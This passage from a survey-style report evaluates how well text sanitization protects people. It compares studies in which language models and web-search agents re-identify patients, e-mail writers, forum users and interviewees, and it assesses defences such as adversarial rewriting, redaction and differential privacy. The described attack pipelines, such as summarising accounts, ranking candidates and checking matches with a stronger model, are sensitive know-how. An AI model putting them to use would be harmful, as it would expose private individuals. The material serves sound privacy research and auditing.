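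Cost doesn't rule out large tests. Each verified match took about three hours and cost €105, so the whole search cost less than €10,000, excluding AI fees and Google's time. Checking the claims is harder to arrange. In the earlier UK census test, only 49% of the 81 claims were correct, and an outside tester usually can't tell which ones. The data holder has to help, as Google did. Most of the small studies on clinical notes also depended on someone with access to the originals.

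A test without an intruder can still be valid, contrary to the strict version of the argument. A hospital doesn't need an intruder to reject a tool with poor recall. Human readers also aren't always the strongest attackers available, since the parrot attack found leaks that they would probably have overlooked. But before a hospital accepts a tool with a good score, it should have people attack the output, along with some notes that contain known leaks. It should also decide whether these people may use private knowledge, since Mozes and Kleinberg's rules would exclude the teacher from Dunmore Falls.

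## Machine attacks that link sanitized text to a person

A program can attack sanitized notes on a much larger scale than a human intruder can, because it can compare each note with every patient a hospital has treated.

Most of these attacks have the same design. The attacker has a sanitized text, a pool of candidates, and some auxiliary information about each candidate, such as a date of birth, a CV or other texts that mention them. A program ranks the candidates by how well they fit the text, and the attack succeeds if the right person comes first.

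For the Halvorsen note, the pool might be the 2,000 patients of one clinic. A random guess would be right 0.05% of the time, so an attack that identifies 2% of the patients is 40 times better than chance. The tester also needs the attack's success rate on the unedited notes. If that is 90%, the sanitizer removed most of what the attack relies on, but if it is 3%, the attack was weak to begin with.

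In most tests, the right person is always among the candidates. Real attackers often can't be sure of that, so some attack programs can give no answer. Testers then report recall, which here means the share of people the attack correctly identifies, and precision, the share of its answers that are right.

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) adapts this design to check documents before release. For each document, a simulated attacker produces a shortlist that contains the true patient with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital can withhold the document or redact more of it. A longer list is less informative, because an attacker with better auxiliary information might narrow it.

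### Matching notes to hospital records

*DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024) was an early clinical test, using sanitized notes about heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. The attack tried to match each note to one of several thousand patients in a database, which held details such as record number, birth date, address, sex and race. The researchers trained two small language models together, one to read notes and one to read patients' details, so that a note and the right patient would get similar numerical representations. The training notes had gone through the same sanitizer as the test notes, so the attack could learn that sanitizer's weaknesses.

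With almost nothing masked, the attack identified about 90% of patients. The researchers then masked more and more of the text with each of three tools. ClinicalBERT protected the notes best, but the attack still identified 9% of patients after ClinicalBERT had masked every identifier it found, which amounted to more than 20% of the text.

Those notes may still have contained identifiers that ClinicalBERT missed, so the 9% doesn't show what would remain after perfect masking. Morris and colleagues examined the successful matches on heavily masked notes and attributed about half of them to quasi-identifiers. In one case, age, sex and city of origin were enough for a match because nobody else in the database shared all three, though someone in a larger database probably would.

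The notes were also easier to attack than average. When the researchers used the first note on file for each patient, accuracy was 5%. They raised it to 90% by choosing notes with many identifiers near the beginning and letting the model read more of each note.

But the attack also failed on some notes that were easy to identify. About half of the lightly masked notes that it matched to the wrong patient still contained an address, a birth date or a record number. A text search for the record number would have done better. A hospital that used this attack as its only check could therefore approve a note that still contained the patient's record number.

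Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, ran a much larger test at New York University's hospital system, with 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients. They sanitized the notes with Philter, the tool developed in San Francisco, and trained models on 80% of the patients to predict six facts from a sanitized note:

- the patient's sex
- the borough of New York where the patient lives, or "other"
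- whether the patient's area has an income above or below the median
- whether the patient's insurance is public or private
- the year of the note
- the month of the note

The models predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, but even for the month they did better than chance. The attack then searches a patient database for everyone who fits the predictions and picks one of them at random. It can also accept several values for a fact, such as the three likeliest boroughs. That makes the group more likely to include the right patient but also makes it larger. The chance of success is

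$$P_{\text{reid}} = P_G \times \frac{1}{|\Omega|}$$

where $P_G$ is the probability that the group includes the right patient and $|\Omega|$ is the number of people in it. For example, if the group includes the patient 10% of the time and has 30 members, the attack succeeds 0.33% of the time.

The best setting correctly matched 0.34% of the roughly 17,000 patients, or about 58 people, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who always guesses the most common values. Sanitized notes clearly contain information about identity. But the attacker would be wrong more than 99% of the time and could not tell which matches were right, because the last step is a random pick.

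Jiang and colleagues apply the rate to the 278 million people in US cities and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 of them. This doesn't follow, because the rate depends on the size of the pool. In a database ten times as large, each group would have about ten times as many members, so the success rate would fall to about a tenth and the expected number of correct matches would stay at about 58. Their estimate is reasonable only if the attacker can already narrow each person to a pool of about 17,000, for example by knowing which hospital wrote the note.

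The attack also requires an unusual database. A voter list doesn't include the month of a hospital visit or the type of insurance, although an insurer's own records would. However, the 0.34% figure reflects only what six crude facts reveal. An attacker who has narrowed the search to 30 people can read the rest of the note, where a detail such as a fall from a stage might identify the patient.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well the model predicted one of the facts, the patient's borough, from sanitized and unedited notes. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%, the model scored 82.8% on unedited notes, 78.4% on sanitized notes and 58.6% when it saw only the diagnosis. Philter had removed the addresses, but the sanitized notes still contained most of the information about where patients lived.

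### Thirteen detectors at once

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) got a much more encouraging result in *The Text Beside the Image* by running 13 detectors on the same text and replacing every name that any of them flagged. They tested this on German cardiology letters, the court judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark, a collection of news and other texts in three languages, and e-mails from the US energy company Enron.

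The e-mails provided the best test of linkage, because the same people appear in many of them. For each of 3,697 people, the attack built a profile of the words that tend to appear around that person's name. It then compared the words around a hidden name with all the profiles. It ranked the right person first 71.98% of the time on unedited e-mails and 0.93% of the time after replacement. A version trained on examples about other people reached 3.94% after replacement, so it was usually wrong, but it was right 146 times as often as chance (0.027%).

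Using fewer of the detectors' flags made linkage easier:

| Names replaced | Recall for people's names | Correct linkage |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by any detector | 99.1% | 0.93% |
| Flagged by at least two | 83.1% | 5.09% |
| Flagged by all | 4.4% | 25.51% |

Lower recall meant more linkage in every configuration tested on the e-mails. Requiring two detectors to agree raised the number of names left in the text from 152 to 1,816.

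Maier and colleagues tried to recover names by comparing how often each surrogate appeared with a public list of name frequencies. If software always replaces a name with the same surrogate, the most common surrogate probably stands for the most common name. The attack recovered nobody in any of the four collections, and the only names it got right were ones that the detectors had missed. The researchers had expected high recall to help the attacker, because better detection leaves more surrogates to match.

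The main drawback was that the 13 detectors together also replaced 38% of the ordinary words in the e-mails. This makes the privacy result harder to interpret. The attack relies on the words around a name, so some of the drop from 71.98% may come from the loss of harmless words that a hospital or company would want to keep.

The medical letters are only weak evidence of better protection, because linkage reached just 2.73% even on the unedited letters, which left little for the sanitizer to prevent. More than half of the patients appear in only one letter, so the attacker has no other letter to compare it with. On the sanitized letters, the untrained attack linked nobody, and the trained one got about one of 138 attempts right, roughly what guessing would achieve.

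The detection scores for these letters also have two limitations. An earlier team had already de-identified the letters, so Maier and colleagues inserted new names, and the 99.98% recall for people's names measures how well the software found those insertions. Dates made up 84.7% of the marked identifying words, but the software left them unchanged by design and the researchers excluded them from the scores. They warn that the dates could identify patients and that anyone releasing such letters should shift them.

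Recall also varied by language. The detectors found 99.1% of the words in people's names in English, 93.2% in Chinese and 87.8% in Arabic. Across all the types of identifier they were meant to replace, they found 98.9%, 86.8% and 61.4%. Maier and colleagues could not measure linkage in Arabic, because the Arabic collection doesn't track people across documents. But the Arabic recall for names is closer to the 83.1% at which e-mail linkage reached 5% than to the 99.1% at which it was below 1%, so the e-mail result is not a safe guide for an organisation releasing Arabic text.

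### Pseudonymous accounts

Pseudonymous accounts reveal much more about their owners than a typical e-mail does about its sender. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can connect such accounts to each other or to real names. The best results reached 68% recall at 90% precision.

One test used 987 profiles from LinkedIn, where people publish their careers under their own names. All of these people also had accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and the task was to find the right account among about 89,000. A language model first removed names, web links and other direct identifiers from the forum users' biographies. The attack then had four steps:

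1. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. A search program finds the 100 accounts whose summaries are most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A model picks the best match, or none, and a stronger model checks it.
4. The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the attack keeps only matches above a chosen threshold.

At 90% precision, the attack found 55.2% of the accounts. With a pool of only 1,000 accounts, it found 68.3%. An adapted version of an older attack, which had matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles, found 0.1%.

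These users were probably easier to find than most, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. They had not been trying to hide, since their forum pages linked to their LinkedIn profiles, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. The sanitization was also light and kept details such as employers and interests.

### Interviews and the open web

Some attacks search for the person among everyone who can be found online. The AI company Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) took the 24 interviews that mentioned a publication and used a language model with web search to match six of them to specific papers. Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their program named 11, and they judged nine of those names to be correct. Each attempt with this type of program cost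 them $1 to $4.

Nobody outside Anthropic can be certain which of these matches are right. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by using 822 simulated interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves by name on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. A language model wrote each interview, about how the person uses AI at work, from the web pages that person had linked to. Wen and Li then removed all personal names, as well as details such as the name of a company the speaker had founded. Human readers could not tell the simulated interviews from real ones in a blind comparison.

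Researchers tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings, most with web search, could identify the speakers in interviews. The five best named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. The main difficulty was finding the right name through search. When it appeared in the search results, the models identified the speaker 91% of the time, but even the best search found it for only 53% of interviews.

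A model could suggest several names, and most were wrong. But the stronger models' confidence was a good guide to which names were correct. When Wen and Li counted only high-confidence answers, precision for the six strongest models with web search rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker who doesn't care which speaker is exposed could discard the low-confidence answers.

Wen and Li next ran an entity recogniser over 143 of the interviews. At least one attacker still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. This figure doesn't apply to all 822 interviews, because the sample included only speakers whom at least one model had already identified. The recogniser also had little left to remove. It changed 0.42% of the characters and left descriptions of jobs and projects in the interviews.

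Removing those descriptions helped more. Wen and Li trained a small model to find the passages that attackers had relied on. Deleting these passages changed 2.64% of the characters and lowered average accuracy from 75.1% to 35.1%. The recogniser lowered it to 62.0%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked about as well as deletion, at 34.2%, but it makes the interview untrue. Some of the models flagged the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

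The success rate for the general public would be far below 48%, because Wen and Li chose people who had published a lot about themselves. They also tried all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, many of which are with people who are not scientists. Only 43, or 3.4%, produced a match that was consistent across repeated runs. That test used a different model and a stricter standard, so the gap between the two rates exaggerates the effect of choosing people with a public presence. But professions differed greatly even within the simulated interviews, where the models identified, with high confidence, an average of 51% of professors but only 6% of actors.

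### Why the success rates differ

| Attack | Pool | Auxiliary information | Success on unedited text | Success on sanitized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Several thousand patients | Hospital's patient details | About 90% | 9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | About 17,000 patients | Six facts per patient | Not reported | 0.34% |
| Maier and colleagues, e-mails | 3,697 people | Words around each person's name | 71.98% | 0.93% to 3.94% |
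| Lermen and colleagues, forum accounts | 89,000 accounts | LinkedIn careers | Not reported | 55.2% |
| Wen and Li | Anyone online | Web search and the model's memory | Not reported | Up to 48.3% |

Other things being equal, a larger pool of people makes an attack harder. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for predicting how much harder. An attack that identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a pool of 10,000. A test on a few hundred patients can therefore greatly overstate the risk in a national database.

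Lermen and colleagues found a slower decline and predicted about 45% recall in a pool of one million, assuming that recall falls by the same amount each time the pool grows tenfold. Rocher and colleagues tested that kind of extrapolation on other attacks and found large errors. They measured success differently, but their result is a good reason not to rely on the 45% figure.

It also matters whether the target is in the pool at all. Suppose an attack names the right person for 50% of the people who are in the pool, names a wrong person for 5% of them, and names someone for 1% of the people who are not in it. If everyone is in the pool, 91% of its answers are right. If only one person in 100 is, about 32% are right, because most of the answers now concern people it could never have identified. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of targets who are in the pool,

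$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,t}{\pi\,t + \pi\,w + (1-\pi)\,f}$$

where $t$, $w$ and $f$ are the three rates in the example, 50%, 5% and 1%.

Lermen and colleagues used this formula to estimate that their attack would keep 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. The evidence for this is thin because they tested only about 5,000 people without a match. The estimate requires that the attack named nobody for any of them. Even with no such errors, the true value of $f$ could be as high as 0.06% by the rule of three. At that value, fewer than 2% of the attack's answers would be right if one target in 10,000 had a match.

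But pool size can't explain the biggest contrast in the table, because the attack on forum accounts did far better than the one on e-mails despite having a larger pool. The forum attack also had much richer auxiliary information. A LinkedIn profile lists employers, schools and dates, and a forum user may mention many of these over the years. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

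Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, found the same pattern using a program that fills in the masked parts of biographies, court judgments and synthetic clinical notes. It recovered more of the hidden text as they gave it more background documents, up to 80%. The largest set of documents included the original version of the text under attack, which few real attackers would have. According to *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), models that reason step by step do better at such tasks, especially with plenty of background knowledge.

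The two sanitizers also removed very different things. The 13 detectors replaced nearly every person's name in the e-mails, along with many ordinary words, while the forum accounts kept most of their biographical detail. The e-mail attack may have relied on names, since someone who always appears alongside the same three colleagues is easy to recognise until software replaces the colleagues' names. If so, the attack's 71.98% on unedited text shows that it can use names, but not that it can use a detail such as a centenary concert. A language model that read the same sanitized e-mails for content might link more of them.

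Better attackers can identify more people from the same data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a sparse version of the Netflix task. The agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a standard matching program. However, a strong model is a useful test only if it tries to identify people. When Wen and Li told the models to protect privacy, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell to 21.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nobody, yet its searches had found the right name for 62% of the speakers, so a tester who looked only at its answers would have concluded that the interviews were safe.

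### When the model remembers the source

A language model can sometimes identify a person without any search because its training data included the original text or other text about that person. Three of the models that Wen and Li tested still identified between 15% and 28% of interview speakers without web access. The interviews were new, so the identifications must have relied on other training data about the speakers.

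Memory also affects the choice between surrogates and placeholders. Maier and colleagues gave a language model a document with one name hidden and asked it to choose the real name from ten candidates, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

| Text | Right with surrogates | Right with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| News and other texts | 29.0% | 63.0% |
| Court judgments | 11.0% | 34.0% |
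| Medical letters | 8.5% | 12.0% |

The order fits what a model is likely to have seen in training, since the news collection is widely copied, the judgments are public and access to the letters is restricted. Maier and colleagues suggest that placeholders let the model recall the real person, while surrogates interfere by supplying a different name.

This doesn't make surrogates safer against a competent attacker. Maier and colleagues replaced each surrogate in the judgments and news texts with a placeholder, which exactly reproduced the placeholder version. An attacker could do much the same with an entity recogniser. Telling the model that the names were fake was enough to raise its success on the judgments from 11.0% to 16.5%. Surrogates may still have the separate benefit of helping to hide a name that the software missed.

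For a hospital, the results on medical letters are the most relevant, because private notes are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Tests on famous court cases or Wikipedia biographies probably overstate what a model can recall about ordinary patients, although the training data may well include a newspaper story about one of them.

### Linkage inside a controlled environment

Some clinical-data researchers think the practical risk is very low when hospitals control access to the text. Ford and colleagues conclude that the chance of re-identifying a patient from well-sanitized notes is close to zero in the UK's secure data environments, such as CRIS in London. In these environments, researchers can't bring in other data without permission, and staff check results before they leave the system.

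Most of the attacks in this section would fail in a secure environment. The attacks on the New York hospitals' notes need a table of patients' details, and the attacks on interviews work best with web search. Ford and colleagues also argue that an intruder who relies on unusual details could re-identify only one patient at a time. This is no longer much of an obstacle on the open web, where a program can repeat the search for a few dollars per person, but it still is in a secure environment, because the program can't reach the web.

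Their evidence about actual harm is weaker. They know of no UK patient who has been re-identified or harmed because health data was shared. They also cite a US study of more than 90 million health records leaked or hacked between 2019 and 2021, which found no case of either. But most of those records came from hospitals' internal servers or e-mails rather than anonymised research data, so thieves would often have had the names already. Victims may also never find out where someone got their details.

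A language model installed inside the environment could still contain details of a case from news coverage in its training data. Access controls also don't protect text that leaves the environment, such as a published judgment or an AI assistant's reply to an insurer.

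## What paraphrasing and language-model rewriting leave inferable

Once a text leaves a controlled environment, the privacy of the people it describes depends only on its content. A language model can reword every sentence and still state the same facts, as in the paraphrased Halvorsen note.

### One sentence, two rewrites

The Halvorsen note describes the accident like this:

> Fell from the stage at the school's centenary concert and broke her left wrist.

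Here are two ways to rewrite it:

> She fractured a wrist when she tumbled off the platform during a hundredth-birthday show at her school.

> Fell at the school and broke her left wrist.

The first version repeats only 4 of the original's 14 words, and no two in a row, but someone could still use it to find the news story about the concert. The second version is much safer because it leaves out the stage and the concert, but it repeats 8 of the 14 words. A check that treats low word overlap as a sign of privacy would rate the first version as safer.

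### An attacker who knows three facts

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how far such checks overstate protection. Their attacker knows three facts about a person and wants to learn the rest of that person's record. The test has four steps:

1. A language model splits each original record into short factual claims.
2. The attacker receives three of those claims, chosen at random and reworded.
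3. A search program compares each of the three with the claims in every sanitized record, by meaning instead of wording, and picks the record with the most matches.
4. A language model rates how much of the original record's information the retrieved record still contains.

The result is a "semantic distance" from 0 (all the information survives) to 1 (none does). For comparison, the researchers calculated a "lexical distance", using word overlap for both the search and the scoring.

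They tested several sanitizers on MedQA, a set of patient descriptions from medical exam questions, and on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. One sanitizer was Microsoft's Azure tool, which masks identifiers such as names and addresses. Another used GPT-4o to anonymise each text and then paraphrase the result.

| Text | Lexical distance | Semantic distance | Records linked correctly |
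|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, unedited | 0.71 | 0.15 | 92% |
| MedQA, Azure | 0.73 | 0.26 | 79% |
| MedQA, sanitized and paraphrased | 0.83 | 0.33 | 70% |
| WildChat, unedited | 0.54 | 0.15 | 97% |
| WildChat, Azure | 0.58 | 0.26 | 82% |
| WildChat, sanitized and paraphrased | 0.74 | 0.38 | 74% |

After paraphrasing, about two-thirds of the information in the MedQA records was still available (a semantic distance of 0.33), and the attack found the right record 70% of the time. The same records look well protected when measured by lexical distance, which was 0.83.

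The contrast between 0.83 and 0.33 is somewhat misleading, though, because even the unedited records had a lexical distance of 0.71. An unedited record shares all its words with the original, so a score that high means the word-based search usually retrieved the wrong record. When Xin and colleagues used a better word-based search, the lexical distance fell to 0.28 for unedited records, 0.34 for Azure's output and 0.66 for the paraphrases. Word matching then gave roughly the right impression of the Azure tool, which had changed little of the text, but it was still badly wrong about the paraphrases.

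A high semantic distance can be misleading for the same reason. When the researchers inspected records that seemed perfectly private, they found that the search had failed to locate them. Someone with a better search program or three different facts might have found them.

### Did the Azure tool expose 74% of the information?

The headline finding is that Azure's tool left 74% of the information in MedQA exposed, calculated as 1 minus the semantic distance of 0.26. By the same calculation, the unedited records exposed only 85%, partly because the search picked the wrong record 8% of the time, so the tool lowered exposure by 11 percentage points. In a separate comparison, the distances were 0.24 for unedited records and 0.30 for Azure's output, a difference of 6 points.

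The tool was designed to remove identifiers, and exam questions have few of those. The excerpts that Xin and colleagues print give an age and a sex but no name. This result would be poor if the tool were supposed to hide everything about a patient, but much of what counts as leakage is symptoms, examination findings and test results, which are the reason for releasing clinical notes.

The researchers measured usefulness by how many exam questions a language model answered correctly. The model got 69% right with the unedited patient descriptions, 67% with Azure's versions and 44% with no description. A sanitizer that removed every claim would get a perfect privacy score but reduce the model's accuracy to 44%.

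A blood test result is harmful mainly if the attacker knows whose it is, so the linkage rates are more informative than the 74%. They also indicate less risk when the attacker has only ordinary knowledge. Three random claims may include laboratory values that only hospital staff would know, whereas the first three claims in a MedQA record usually give the patient's age, sex and main complaint, which a colleague might know. With those first three claims, the attack found the right record 91% of the time in unedited text, 62% after Azure's tool and 61% after paraphrasing. Both methods clearly reduced the risk, but it remained serious.

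Some of the exposed information also came from what the attacker already knew. Xin and colleagues scored the three known claims without any released record and found that these claims revealed about 20% of the information in MedQA and 35% in WildChat.

The test is least convincing for synthetic records. In one example, the attack matched a 34-year-old woman in her first pregnancy to an invented 26-year-old with similar blood results. The researchers count the pregnancy and the abnormal results as leaks. But the generator had received the exam question and its answer, so it may have produced both details without copying them from the 34-year-old's description.

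The scoring model seems reliable at judging whether a record supports a claim. Three of the researchers rated 580 claims by hand and agreed closely with one another, and the model's ratings correlated strongly with theirs (0.95 in the paper's text, 0.919 in one of its tables). The researchers did not rate whether the claims were private, so these results are not evidence about that.

A simpler check counted how many of the identifiers flagged by Azure's detector survived, with higher scores meaning fewer did. Azure's output scored 0.99 out of 1 on MedQA. That was almost guaranteed, because the output was made by removing what the same company's detector flagged.

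### Rewriting until the guesses fail

Paraphrasing preserves facts because the model has no instructions about which ones are dangerous. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with adversarial anonymization, the loop of guessing and rewriting described earlier. One model guesses the writer's personal attributes and explains which clues it used, and a second model rewrites the text to remove those clues. The method covers eight attributes: age, sex, location, occupation, education, income, relationship status and place of birth.

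In one example, an online post praises Belgian beer and uses the word "yebo", which is Zulu for "yes". One model guessed that the author was in South Africa. A second model changed "yebo" to "indeed" and removed a mention of coastal winds, and the next guesses were the United States, Canada and Australia. The rewritten post still revealed that its author was a school principal, because the rewrite was meant to hide only location. Azure's tool masked "Belgian", "afternoon" and "students" in the post but left "yebo" in place.

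The main test used 426 profiles of real Reddit users, with GPT-4 as the final attacker. The attacker guessed 86.7% of the labelled attributes correctly from the unedited text, 66.3% after Azure's tool had edited it, 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 and 41.6% after five. Without the first model's guesses to guide it, GPT-4 as the rewriter did about ten points worse at hiding the attributes after five rounds. A program that only paraphrased the posts made little difference.

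The rewriting worked best on precise details. After three rounds, the attacker correctly identified the city 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after Azure's tool, but it still identified the country 46.1% of the time.

The remaining 41.6% isn't all leakage, because some guesses would be right without any evidence. A coin toss would get half of the 244 sex labels right, which is 14% of all 863 labels. Staab and colleagues noticed that the attacker sometimes guessed an author's sex from a topic such as lipstick after the rewriter had removed every direct mention of it. It is debatable whether a text leaks its author's sex when the guess relies only on a stereotype.

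The method did less well on the MedQA records, where Xin and colleagues ran three rounds with GPT-4o. It hides eight attributes, which leaves unusual sets of test results visible. Semantic distance rose to 0.53, but the attack still linked 54% of records, and accuracy on the exam questions fell to 62%.

Later researchers have changed parts of the method. *IncogniText* (2024) gives the rewriter the attacker's reasoning and a false target value, such as a wrong income or age, so that the attacker confidently guesses the false value. That may hide the truth well, but it would be unacceptable in a medical record. Other variants aim to run on the user's own computer, so that the unedited text never goes to an outside company.

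### When a different attacker does the testing

In the Reddit test, GPT-4 rewrote text to defeat its own guesses and then graded the result. Staab and colleagues repeated the grading with other models to see whether this affected the results. For the first four rounds, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model they used agreed closely with GPT-4. In the fifth, GPT-4 overestimated the protection by about four percentage points. Weaker attacking models made larger errors, missing clues that the stronger models found.

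Training a rewriter against one attacker could make the problem worse. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model to rewrite text, rewarding it when a fixed earlier version of the model could no longer confidently infer the writer's attributes. They then tested the rewrites against a much stronger attacker, GLM-5, using invented online comments. GLM-5 correctly inferred 62.0% of attributes from the unedited comments, 61.0% after Azure's tool, 53.8% after ordinary paraphrasing and 19.5% after the most aggressive rewriting, but the most aggressive rewrites scored only 0.42 out of 1 for preserving meaning.

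In one variant, the rewriter was penalised only when the fixed attacker guessed correctly. GLM-5 guessed 43.0% of attributes on a harder set of comments rewritten this way, compared with 37.7% when the rewriter was penalised for any confident guess. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh conclude that the rewriter had learned to disguise clues just enough to fool the weaker attacker. This is plausible, since training against a fixed check rewards exploiting its mistakes. However, this variant also preserved more useful content, so it may have left more clues because it changed less of the text.

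The attackers in these tests could only read the text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* had attackers with web search try to name the speakers in 53 of Anthropic's published interviews. An earlier attack had already identified all 53 speakers, so the paper's re-identification rates don't apply to ordinary interviews.

| Method | Named by GPT-5.1 | Named by GPT-5.4-mini | Named by Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
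|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, an entity recogniser | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with a wider list of attributes | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

The choice of attacker made a large difference. GPT-5.1 named 26 speakers in the Presidio versions and GPT-5.4-mini named 40, so a tester who used only GPT-5.1 would have missed at least 14 people. The detailed instructions protected fewer people than the brief ones, perhaps because they also told the rewriter what to preserve.

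AURA, the method proposed in the paper, first uses a web-search model to look for identifying details beyond the usual eight attributes, then rewrites only the risky passages. With these extra details included, the number of successful identifications across the three attackers fell from 32 to 10 in one version of AURA, from 18 to 11 in another and from 20 to 11 in the third. All three versions improved, but with only 53 interviews the size of the benefit is uncertain. The improvement fits an earlier finding by Krčo and colleagues that a similar rewriter protected people much better when it was given the exact attributes to hide.

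A list of attributes to hide also has to include those of everyone who needs protection. Oh and colleagues found that methods designed to protect one person can leave others in the same text less protected. A rewriter told to hide Ruth Halvorsen's identity might leave enough about her husband for someone to identify them both.

### Security policies instead of attributes

Many documents contain secrets that are not personal attributes. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested whether models can follow a written policy, such as keeping instructors' names or all strategic business plans confidential. The benchmark has 187 policies and 514 texts, mostly e-mails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and some student essays.

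Language models and two human experts broke the texts into 8,053 propositions, each a single fact that a reader could state or infer. For example, if an e-mail says its author attended a company's internal meeting, one proposition may be that the author works there. The experts also marked which propositions violated which policies. The security score is the share of sensitive propositions that a reader can no longer infer after redaction, and the utility score is the share of the other propositions that survive.

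The researchers tested eleven models with three methods: masking, one round of adversarial rewriting, and two rounds. They also redacted the texts by hand at three levels of strictness.

| Method | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, masking | 36.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1, one rewrite | 68.2% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4.1, two rewrites | 77.0% | 44.4% |
| By hand, least strict | 62.8% | 85.2% |
| By hand, most strict | 72.6% | 57.5% |

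The highest security score was 80.9%, from GPT-5-mini after two rewrites, but the rewritten text kept only 37.6% of the harmless information. Masking gave similar results whichever model did it. With rewriting, every gain in security lowered utility, and people balanced the two much better than the models did. These models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better.

One Enron e-mail shows why the security scores stay well below 100%. Its writer recommended an employee for a cash award because she had covered for an absent colleague and worked seven days a week for two months. Three rewrites removed the names and the working hours, but the text still described a team member who had taken on extra work during a colleague's absence and deserved an award. Anyone in that office could probably have identified her.

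The scores also depend heavily on the model used to judge what a reader can infer. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge for their main results. When they gave GPT-4.1's masked texts to other judges, the security score ranged from 31.8% with GPT-4.1-nano to 86.6% with GPT-5. The three methods kept the same ranking, so the benchmark is useful for comparing methods, but its percentages don't measure how much a real attacker could learn.

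The strongest judge found the fewest leaks, which the instructions may explain. They asked whether each proposition was true according to the text, and allowed only inferences that necessarily follow. A strict judge would reject a proposition that is merely likely, even though a good guess may be enough for an attacker.

Redaction is even harder when the text arrives in pieces, because a later sentence can make an earlier one revealing. GPT-4.1-nano's security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2% when it had to redact each passage before seeing the next.

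### Adding noise

None of these rewriting methods comes with a privacy guarantee. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any single record can change a program's output, but in published tests it has often ruined the text.

Xin and colleagues trained a generator on the MedQA records with and without differential privacy and had it write new patient descriptions.

| Generator | Semantic distance | Exam questions answered correctly | Coherence, from 1 to 5 |
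|---|---|---|---|
| Without differential privacy | 0.52 | 61% | 3.48 |
| ε = 1,024 | 0.90 | 42% | 2.23 |
| ε = 3 | 0.92 | 41% | 2.04 |

Almost nothing about the original patients remained. But with differential privacy, the evaluating model did slightly worse on the exam questions than the 44% it scored with no patient description, so a doctor might be better off without these records. One record describes a man in good general health with no abnormalities, then reports tenderness throughout his back and limbs and a growth in his abdomen.

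The formal guarantee can't explain the privacy score at ε = 1,024. At that setting, it allows the inclusion of a patient's record to make an output up to $e^{1024}$ times more likely, which is no practical limit. The noise added during training probably left the model too damaged to reproduce anything specific, whether private or useful. Xin and colleagues tested only one training method, on the old and very small model GPT-2, and they say that better methods may lose less. Their results are a reason to distrust this generator, but not differential privacy in general.

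Word-by-word methods have a similar problem. *DP-MLM* replaces words with random choices from a language model's predictions. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* reports that in the interview test, attackers identified none of the 53 speakers when DP-MLM ran at ε = 10, but the rewritten interviews retained 0.0% of the useful information. At ε = 140, the interviews retained 59.3% of it, and attackers identified 4 to 10 speakers. AURA did better on both measures, although it offers no privacy guarantee.

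The guarantee at ε = 10 also covers only one word at a time, so the total ε for a 1,000-word interview can reach 10,000.

### Recovering the original from noisy text

Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* that a language model can sometimes recover the original text from a sanitized version. Their sanitizer turns each word into a list of numbers, adds random noise, and replaces the word with the one whose numbers are now nearest. They gave the sanitized text to a language model, told it that it might have seen the original, and asked it to write it out.

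At ε = 12, the attack succeeded on 94.01% of passages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 91.2% with GPT-4o and 72.18% with the largest Llama 2 model. Its success rate was also high at ε = 8, but it had no significant effect at ε = 4, where too little of the original text remained.

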